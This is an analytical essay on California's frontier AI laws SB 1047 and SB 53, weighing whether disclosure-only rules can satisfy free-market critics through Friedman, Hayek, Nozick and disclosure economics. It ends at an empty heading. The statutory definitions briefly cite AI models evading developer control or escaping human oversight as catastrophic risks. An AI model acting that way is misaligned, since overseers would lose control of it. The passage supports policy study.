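# Transparency and disclosure rules for frontier AI as the minimum that free-market critics will accept

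## What free-market critics opposed in SB 1047, and what SB 53 changed

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most powerful models to publish how they guard against catastrophe. They also forbid false statements about that work and protect employees who report danger. California enacted the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

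Some advocates of AI safety rules see a possible compromise in the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. They argue that people who distrust regulation can still accept a disclosure-only law, which requires companies to reveal their practices and not misstate them but doesn't set safety standards or require approval before release. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what opponents of SB 1047 disliked about it, because a law that drops only the parts they minded least won't win them over.

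*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), took more than 10^26 computing operations. *Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A *safety framework*, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", is the document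 in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Only *large frontier developers*, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates, have to publish one.

### Three groups of critics

Free-market critics are people and organizations that oppose most AI regulation on grounds of economic liberty. They fall into at least three groups, which want different things from a law.

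Libertarian and conservative think tanks judge a rule by principle. They ask whether anyone has shown a harm, whether existing fraud and negligence law already covers it, and how much discretion the rule gives officials. They can object to a cheap rule as easily as an expensive one, even if it requires only a one-page form, because they think the state has no business demanding it.

Pro-market legislators must vote yes or no on a finished bill. They weigh the cost to firms in their state, the size of any new agency, and how their vote will look to constituents. They can support a bill they would never have written, so amendments can win their votes even when a think tank would still oppose the bill.

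Technology investors and trade groups look at which firms a law covers, what compliance costs and how large a lawsuit could grow. They can dislike an exemption as much as a duty if the exemption favours a rival. For example, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, repeated an objection they had made to SB 1047 in a joint letter on SB 53. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis for a hearing that September. It argues that a law should be based on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer, because small firms can also build risky models, and it gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. An investor in small AI companies has good reason to want small developers exempted.

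### What SB 1047 required, and the objections to it

*Senate Bill No. 1047*, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

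SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that specified its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state Attorney General access to the full version. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

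These rules targeted a harm that nobody had yet observed, so critics could object to them on principle. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis for its July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), summarises the critics' view that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. SB 1047 was especially open to this complaint because a developer had to specify protections against a model's dangers before the model existed.

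Defenders could fairly reply that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and that the bill let developers decide whether to release a model without a licensing office's approval. But negligence law usually applies only after an injury, whereas SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek penalties over an imminent threat to public safety. A better reply is the danger of waiting. In the July analysis, the committee quotes the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary, but a sudden leap in capabilities could make later ones useless. SB 1047 did not settle whether rules should wait for demonstrated harm. People who insist on waiting have to explain what to do when the first such harm might be a mass-casualty event, but without that requirement, supporters of a rule have to explain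 what would ever count against it.

Critics also objected to making developers liable for other people's misuse. For violations that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Developers could also owe compensatory and punitive damages. The bill voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers and directed courts to disregard corporate structures that developers had built to escape it. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes the result as a form of liability on model developers and reports staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including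 OpenAI.

The phrase "materially enabled" extended this liability to misuse. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on a power grid, the developer could be held liable for having supplied it. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from software combined with the model if the model had not materially contributed to that harm. The Attorney General also had to prove a violation of the statute, so misuse alone was not enough. For investors, the uncertainty was probably a bigger problem than the rule itself, since a court would decide only after a disaster whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

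SB 1047 would also have created a regulator, the Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, and no member could have held a financial interest in a company the board supervised. Each year, a state agency would have written regulations, subject to the board's approval, to reset the computing thresholds and set the rules for audits. The agency would also have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risk, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. That wording would concern anyone worried about official discretion, because a company could have read the whole statute in 2024 without knowing what it would require in 2028.

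The audits raised a similar worry on a smaller scale. SB 1047 required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, but gave the agency until January 2027 to issue the rules those auditors would follow. The bill also required firms that rent out very large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and IP addresses of any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. These firms had to keep their compliance records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing. A libertarian can object to this part of the bill without any view on AI, because it makes private companies monitor their own customers.

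Critics also objected to SB 1047's effect on start-ups and on open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. The complaint about start-ups was weaker than it sounds, because very few small companies spend $100 million training one model. But the threshold was based on the model's cost and not the company's income, so a young firm that had raised a lot of money and earned none of it back would have had to meet all the bill's requirements.

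The complaint had more substance for open models. The duties on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports covered only copies under the developer's control, so they did not apply to weights already released. The duties to assess risk and to take reasonable care over safeguards had no such limit. A developer had to consider whether copies modified by others posed an unreasonable risk, and the bill's definition of modification included "removing safeguards", which anyone with the weights can attempt. The same standard of care was a much heavier burden on companies that give their weights away, because they cannot watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as companies that sell access through their own servers can.

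### The veto and the expert group

Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly overlapped with these objections. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. But his main criticism was that the bill targeted the wrong models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company deployed a system and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one.

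Much of this is a case for regulating more models, or different ones. It is closer to the trade groups' complaint about size thresholds than to libertarian think tanks' objections. Newsom rejected the libertarian position outright. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, and asked for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reports that his office, in its announcement, likewise said the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution".

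On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Its findings were published on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report does not argue for or against any particular bill, but offers principles under the motto "trust but verify".

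Trust here means letting the industry's own expertise shape safety practice. Verification requires companies to publish information about their systems, outsiders to check safety claims independently, employees to be able to report problems without retaliation, and developers to report harmful events after release. The group argues for this because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and have not settled on norms for sharing what they know. It compares them with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

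In the dispute over unproven harm, Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence "not only observed harms" but also predictions from modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. A think tank that wants demonstrated injury before regulation would reject that standard, but it may find the policy based on it more acceptable, because a duty to disclose produces evidence and commits the state to very little else.

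### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener's second bill took up the disclosure half of SB 1047 and left most of the rest behind.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models in scope** | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; some costly fine-tuned versions | General-purpose models over 10^26 operations; no cost test |
| **Companies in scope** | Every developer of such a model; operators of large computing clusters | Every frontier developer for basic duties; the heavier ones only above $500 million in revenue |
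| **Duties before training** | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, written safety protocol | None tied to the start of training |
| **Duties at release** | Risk assessment, reasonable safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | A published transparency report; no ban on release |
| **Safety document** | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses its own commitments, publishes them and must keep them |
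| **Third-party audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| **Incident reports** | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| **Power to change the thresholds** | State agency, with approval from a new board | The Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General |
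| **Maximum civil penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Most of the objections to SB 1047 do not apply to SB 53. The act creates no new board and imposes no shutdown duty on developers and no duties on operators of computing clusters. Developers face civil penalties only for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or failures to follow their own frameworks, regardless of what third parties do with the model. The act leaves existing remedies alone, so a victim can still sue a developer under ordinary negligence law.

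The last of those grounds complicates the label "disclosure-only". A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the state does enforce safety practices, but only those the company has chosen. Free-market think tanks could reasonably disagree about whether this is regulation or holding a firm to its word.

SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* incorrectly gives fines of up to US$10 million for repeated violations. The committee's September analysis records that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and the lower figure appears in both the enacted text and the 2026 edition of the code in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*. Because the revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent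 of their annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the severe consequences Newsom asked for in 2024. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

SB 53 does less to meet the objections Newsom himself had raised. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, so the smaller, specialised models he worried about remain outside the law. The expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. It had also stressed independent evaluation, but the law requires no audit. A large developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and may lawfully use none. Verification depends on employees who speak up, incident reports, and an Attorney General willing to sue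 over a false statement. A think tank opposed to mandates, or an investor concerned about costs, would probably call these limited checks an improvement, and an advocate who wanted SB 1047 would call them a concession needed to get any law passed.

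## The argument that disclosure prevents fraud and informs buyers

The free-market case for a disclosure-only law rests on two beliefs its intended audience already holds, that markets depend on honest dealing and that the state may punish sellers who lie. Developers test their own frontier models for dangerous abilities, but a hospital or bank that buys access to a model knows little about it beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. The advocate concludes that the state should make developers reveal what they know about the dangers and leave the rest to the market. Under such a law, buyers would read the disclosures and buy from developers they trust, without an official deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

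Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure would inform consumers. They say outsiders know too little about how developers acquire data, what they do about safety and security, how they test models before release, and what effects those models have afterwards. They argue that more openness would improve competition as well as accountability. This is plausible, since a developer can't win customers with careful testing that nobody can see.

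A libertarian can accept all of this and still oppose a disclosure law, because the government's power to punish lies doesn't include a power to require disclosure.

### What Friedman, Hayek and Nozick let the state do about fraud

*A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970), says that a business has one social responsibility, to increase its profits within the rules of the game, which he described as "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Advocates of a disclosure law can quote this phrase, but it supports their case only weakly. Friedman was telling executives not to spend their shareholders' money on good causes. He took the rules of society as given and did not discuss which ones a legislature should write.

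Eight years earlier, Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, had taken up that question for occupations such as medicine and distinguished three degrees of control. Under registration, people who do a certain job must put their names on an official list. Under certification, the state vouches for those who pass a test but lets others do the job too. Under licensing, nobody may do the job without permission.

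Friedman thought that enforcing contracts was the state's job, and fraud breaks a contract. He was much less sure that the state should act before any fraud had occurred, calling it "dubious that one should go very far" in that direction because it interferes with voluntary contracts. But he allowed that some trades, such as taxi driving, might invite fraud so strongly that the state should keep a list of the people in them. If every taxi driver must display a number, a passenger who is robbed can identify the driver by remembering it.

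In Friedman's discussion, the best support for a disclosure law is probably the taxi number. The law forces the driver to make this statement, which costs little, sets no standard of driving, and makes the ordinary law against theft easier to enforce. A published safety framework could do the same for the law against fraud. It is hard to prove that a company lied when it has said only that it takes safety seriously. If it has promised in writing to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, a prosecutor can prove that it skipped a test.

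Friedman also wrote that if people are too ignorant to judge a practitioner, "all that is needed is to make the relevant information available". He meant this as an argument for certification over licensing, and he expected private firms to supply most of the information, as consumer magazines, testing laboratories and department stores that wanted to keep their customers' trust already did. He saw one weakness in the private system. A certifier can't easily stop a paying customer from passing the results on, so it may not earn enough to do the work, and the state might then have to step in. This applies fairly well to AI, because the main findings of a safety evaluation can spread online within hours. But it is a reason for the state to pay for testing, and requiring developers to publish their own test results needs a further argument.

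The economist Friedrich Hayek came closer to endorsing disclosure. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he described the prevention of fraud and deception, "including exploitation of ignorance", as a large task that legislators had not finished. The phrase arguably covers a seller who keeps quiet about a known defect, because the seller exploits the buyer's ignorance even without lying. Hayek also thought competition needs channels of information, some of which private enterprise could never adequately provide.

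In the same book, Hayek accepted rules on how firms produce things, such as special precautions with poisons, if the benefits exceeded the costs and the rules affected all potential producers equally. SB 53's revenue threshold doesn't meet the second condition, so the trade groups that objected to size thresholds could cite him in support.

Hayek's later work is less helpful to the advocate. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he explained that deception resembles coercion because the deceiver manipulates "the data on which a person counts" to make him serve someone else's ends, so the state may prevent both. But he also observed that most laws in a free society forbid certain acts or enforce obligations people took on voluntarily, rather than ordering people to do particular things. A duty to write and publish a safety framework is an order to do a particular thing.

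Hayek, however, thought a threat of coercion is far less objectionable when people know about it in advance and can avoid it. SB 53's publication duties apply only to companies that choose to train frontier models. Holding large developers to their own frameworks also resembles enforcing a voluntary promise, although the resemblance is imperfect because the law required them to promise something.

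Of the three, the philosopher Robert Nozick left the least room for mandatory disclosure. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. He argued that a larger state would violate people's rights "not to be forced to do certain things", as quoted in a commentary on the book from the libertarian foundation FEE. A company required to publish a document can object on that ground.

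Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted even less government than Nozick, made the practical version of this objection in *Power and Market*. He argued that a buyer who is sold straw as breakfast food can already get redress for fraud, and that official quality standards and inspectors would only make the market more rigid and protect established firms from competition.

A hypothetical case shows how a ban on fraud differs from a duty to disclose. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. If the developer advertises that the model passed every weapons test, it has lied to its customers, and Friedman, Hayek and Nozick would all let the state act. If it sells the model and says nothing about weapons, it would violate a duty to disclose but mostly not a ban on lies, although existing fraud law does cover some misleading half-truths.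 The duty to disclose also applies to developers who have deceived nobody, so advocates have to defend it as a precaution rather than as a punishment for fraud, and Friedman's doubts about precautions then apply.

Friedman and Hayek offer a better argument in their passages on harm to strangers. Friedman thought the state had no reason to intervene when an incompetent physician harms only his own patient, since the patient chose him. But if the physician's bad treatment starts an epidemic, it harms people who never chose him, and Friedman conceded that everyone might then accept limits on who can practise. Hayek similarly argued that prices stop working properly when nobody can charge a factory's owner for the damage caused by its smoke. In his chapter on risk, Nozick also lets people prohibit some dangerous activities, provided they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

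SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers this kind of harm, including, in some cases, a literal epidemic. But the argument also supports stronger rules than a disclosure-only law, because Friedman was discussing whether to license physicians, which goes far beyond asking them to publish their methods. A critic who accepts the epidemic example has agreed that the state may act, but still has to compare disclosure with liability and licensing. For medicine, Friedman himself preferred to abolish licensing and rely on liability for fraud and negligence. Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, as it easily could in a catastrophe.

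### Why sellers might disclose without a law

Economists have another reply to the advocate, which doesn't depend on a view of rights. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers may reveal everything without a legal duty to, as long as the state stops them from lying.

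Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and that they may stay silent but not lie. Buyers would pay a silent seller the price of an average product, so every seller with a better product can get a higher price by proving its quality. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones are below average and offer them less. The best of the remaining sellers then has a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Buyers can therefore infer the quality of a silent seller's product, and a ban on lying gives them as much information as a duty to disclose would.

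This result should appeal to a libertarian, because it makes the narrower power sufficient. But it holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers know that the seller has the information, and buyers assume the worst when the seller stays silent. People are not very good at making that last assumption. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which players could send or withhold a truthful report. Players who received no report overestimated the withheld result, so players with bad results could profit from withholding them.

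For AI, the conditions about cost and about what buyers value matter most. A small example with invented numbers shows how they interact.

Suppose the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, measured as the benefit in money to everyone a model could affect. Disclosure costs a developer *c*. Buyers pay for a share *s* of the safety they expect. If *s* is 0.1, they pay for a tenth of it, because the other nine tenths of the benefit goes to other people.

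A developer with quality *q* that discloses earns *sq* − *c* from its safety. If every developer below some threshold *t* stays silent, the silent ones have an average quality of *t*/2, and buyers pay each of them *st*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

*st* − *c* = *st*/2, so *t* = 2*c*/*s*.

With *c* = 10 and *s* = 1, the threshold is 20. Four in five developers disclose, and buyers correctly guess that the rest have an average quality of 10. Grossman and Milgrom's result mostly holds. The table shows what happens when buyers value less of the safety and the cost stays at 10.

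| Share of safety that buyers pay for (*s*) | Quality below which developers stay silent (*t*) | Developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 200 | None |

At *s* = 0.1 the threshold is 200, twice the highest possible quality, so nobody discloses. Even a developer with a perfect safety score would earn 10 and spend all of it on disclosure, whereas it would earn 5, the price of average safety, by staying silent.

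Buyers pay for some kinds of AI safety. A company that uses a model to write software suffers directly if the model leaks its data or deletes its files, so developers have good reason to advertise their record on such failures. But if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, the software company bears only its share of the danger as one member of the public. The *s* for safety from catastrophic risks is probably very small.

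The burden of disclosure is harder to judge. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to write a document. It may worry more that competitors could learn about its research from the document and that plaintiffs' lawyers could find evidence in it.

The claim that sellers will disclose unprompted is therefore weakest for catastrophic risk. But the consumer argument for a mandate also weakens when the people at risk are not the buyers. Suppose a law forces every developer in the example to disclose, with *s* at 0.1. A developer that raises its safety by 10 points can then charge only 1 more, although the improvement is worth 10 to the people it protects. Buyers have the information but still have little reason to act on it.

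The example also counts against a mandate when *s* is 1, because the law would force the remaining fifth of developers to spend 10 each telling buyers what they had already guessed on average. That money would be wasted unless the prospect of publication made those developers improve their models, and the example can't show whether it would.

### What studies of mandated disclosure have found

Economists have studied the question longest in the stock market, where American companies have had to publish information since the 1930s. George Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, tested whether the rules for selling new shares had helped buyers. He compared large new issues from 1923–28, before the rules, with those from 1949–55, after them, tracking their prices against the market for five years. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to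 the market in the first year. Stigler concluded that the rules had done little for investors.

The 1920s and the 1950s differed in many ways besides securities law, which complicates Stigler's comparison. Returns on new issues also varied less in the later period, which could mean the rules had spared investors some of the worst investments. Stigler thought the rules might simply have kept risky young companies out of the market. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed both his data and his reading of them the year his study appeared.

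George Benston used a better design in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required listed companies to report their sales, among other things. About 62 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already did so, and the rest had to start. If investors valued the new information, the shares of the two groups should have moved differently as the law took effect. Benston found no significant difference. But most companies in both groups already published their profits and balance sheets, so the law may have added too little information to have a detectable effect on prices.

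Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, studied a law that extended disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded through dealers rather than on an exchange. The economists matched these companies with similar exchange-listed companies, which the law did not affect. Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent more than the comparison group. They also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

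This is the strongest of the three studies, since it compares affected and unaffected companies over the same months, and many of the affected companies had disclosed little before. The economists warn that they can't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of the companies' own insiders. Even so, critics who cite Stigler and Benston to show that mandates don't work are relying on weaker evidence.

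Financial disclosure to shareholders differs greatly from AI disclosure, however. Shareholders themselves lose money if a company hides bad news, so their *s* is close to 1. They also receive audited figures that they can compare across companies, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework in its own terms.

Restaurant hygiene is the most cited example outside finance. In 1998, Los Angeles County began having restaurants post their inspection results as a letter grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. For years their study was the best evidence that a simple disclosure rule could make people safer.

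The finding about illness has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades, and illness then fell back across the region. They found the same apparent effect when they ran the test on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

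Their re-analysis leaves open whether restaurants became cleaner, but it removes the main evidence that diners became healthier. Ho later served as a senior adviser on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, so at least one expert involved in California's case for transparency knew how badly a famous finding about disclosure could fail on re-analysis.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider explain more generally why disclosure mandates disappoint. People meet far too many disclosures to read them all, often can't understand the ones they do read, and may not know what to do with the information even when they understand it. Legislators keep passing such laws anyway, because disclosure looks inexpensive and offends few people. That is a problem for anyone who recommends disclosure rules mainly because opponents will accept them.

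The evidence that people don't read the fine print is strong. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Advocates of AI disclosure can answer that they always expected journalists, insurers, rival researchers and the purchasing departments of large companies to read safety frameworks on behalf of ordinary users. Similarly, few small shareholders study company filings, but stock prices reflect what analysts find in them. The answer is reasonable, but it gives up much of the consumer argument, because information passed on by specialists can put pressure on a developer in several ways, and losing customers may be the least important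 of them.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal

Two people on opposite sides of the argument over SB 1047 made a case for transparency that depends much less on customers. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after the veto. Ball, who had criticised the bill, was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance and alignment at OpenAI and now ran the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They still disagreed about the bill but had found in private conversation that they agreed about much else.

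They wrote that AI might matter about as much as word processing, or it might come to exceed human abilities in general. The people best placed to judge which is more likely are employed by a few companies that rarely publish their most advanced research. Voters and legislators therefore have to decide whether to regulate a technology they can't assess. They might pass "clueless laws" that do harm, or fail to act when they should.

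Both halves of that worry matter to free-market critics, who have as much reason to fear a badly informed law as safety advocates have to fear no law. Ball and Kokotajlo also warned about power, saying that companies could build world-changing systems more or less in secret, known only to their own staff and perhaps the top of the American government. A libertarian who distrusts the state should dislike that prospect at least as much as a safety advocate does.

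They proposed four measures, and thought that either a law or voluntary commitments could put each of them into practice.

**Disclosure of new capabilities.** A developer would tell the public when it first observed that a model under development had reached a major new capability, but would not have to explain how it got there. The developer would define "major" in its own safety plan, so a company with a vague plan would seldom have to announce anything. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could make the announcement and keep the company's name secret. An anonymous announcement would not help a customer choose between two products, so it makes sense only if it is meant for the public and its representatives.

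Ball and Kokotajlo argued that developers should publish the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic had already published the "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models, and OpenAI had published its "model spec", which describes ideal behaviour for ChatGPT. Publication would let users tell whether a strange response was intended or a fault, and let outsiders spot mistakes in the documents, much as programmers find bugs in open-source code. Above all, Ball and Kokotajlo argued, people deserve to know what principles guide systems that may run through the whole economy and government.

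The first of these reasons is a fairly good consumer argument, since a user who knows what a model should do can complain when it does something else. The two companies had also published documents of this kind without any legal duty, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. These documents show a product in a good light and concern behaviour that paying users notice, so the companies' willingness to publish them is weak evidence that they would volunteer bad results from a weapons test.

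One disclosure rule would have developers publish safety cases, which are arguments that a model will follow its intended goals, or at least that it won't cause a catastrophe. Developers would remove sensitive material, and scientists and the public could then criticise the arguments. No regulator would have to approve them. This rule would require more than a list of procedures, because developers would have to give reasons that other people could challenge. The argument that disclosure informs buyers supports this rule least, since very few customers could judge a safety case.

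**Protection for whistleblowers.** Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks. They thought the whistleblower protections in the final version of SB 1047 were "reasonably close to the ideal" and suggested starting from them. Ball, a prominent critic of the bill, was therefore willing to keep one part of it almost unchanged. The other three measures rely on developers to describe themselves truthfully, and whistleblowers can expose those that don't.

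Ball and Kokotajlo expected transparency rules to have fewer drawbacks than other rules and to win wider support. They offered no evidence that support would be wider, and their own agreement shows only that one critic and one advocate could settle on a list. Their case uses little of the anti-fraud argument and rests instead on informed self-government, which people can accept without believing that any customers will switch to a safer model.

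Disclosure also raises a different worry for free-market critics, because the information could lead legislators to regulate more. The AI developer Anthropic argues in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence they need to judge whether further regulation is warranted. Friedman warned that registration tends to lead to certification, and certification to licensing, as established firms press for rules that keep newcomers out. A critic who expects the same of AI could oppose even a disclosure law that costs almost nothing, because of the rules that might follow it.

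But keeping legislators uninformed is a poor way to prevent regulation. The California Legislature passed SB 1047 before any state law required frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

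## What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that covers all its frontier models. It also requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model it releases. Both duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

### The safety framework

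The text of the act appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. It requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
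3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
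8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The act doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how dangerous a model must be before the company has to withhold it. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company that never uses outside evaluators can satisfy the fifth topic by disclosing that it doesn't use them.

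A large developer faces a civil penalty under SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would recommend vague text. Suppose one company promises that biologists will test every model before release, and that it won't release any model that makes a novice more than 10% more likely to produce a pathogen. Another writes that its safety team considers the relevant evidence and applies safeguards as appropriate. Both have described an approach, but the second company has promised almost nothing that it could break.

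Every company uses the same ten topics as headings but decides for itself what to write under them. This is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's findings in the act, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but must update it only "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also seems to let a company drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the revised framework at the end of the month. Customers could then choose the model while the company's website still shows the old framework.

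### The transparency report and redactions

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The basic report is close to Friedman's numbered taxi, since it mostly lets the public identify the developer and contact it.

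A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can include these in a system card, the technical document developers already tend to publish with a new model. The committee complained that system cards vary so widely in depth that some models can look safer than others when they aren't. The act prescribes no common format, so this variation could persist.

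A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others. The framework still has to cover internal models, and large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks those models pose.

Developers may redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The act assigns nobody to check the redactions. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full safety protocol on request. Under SB 53, a prosecutor would probably have to seek the redacted text during an investigation or lawsuit.

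### Three invented developers

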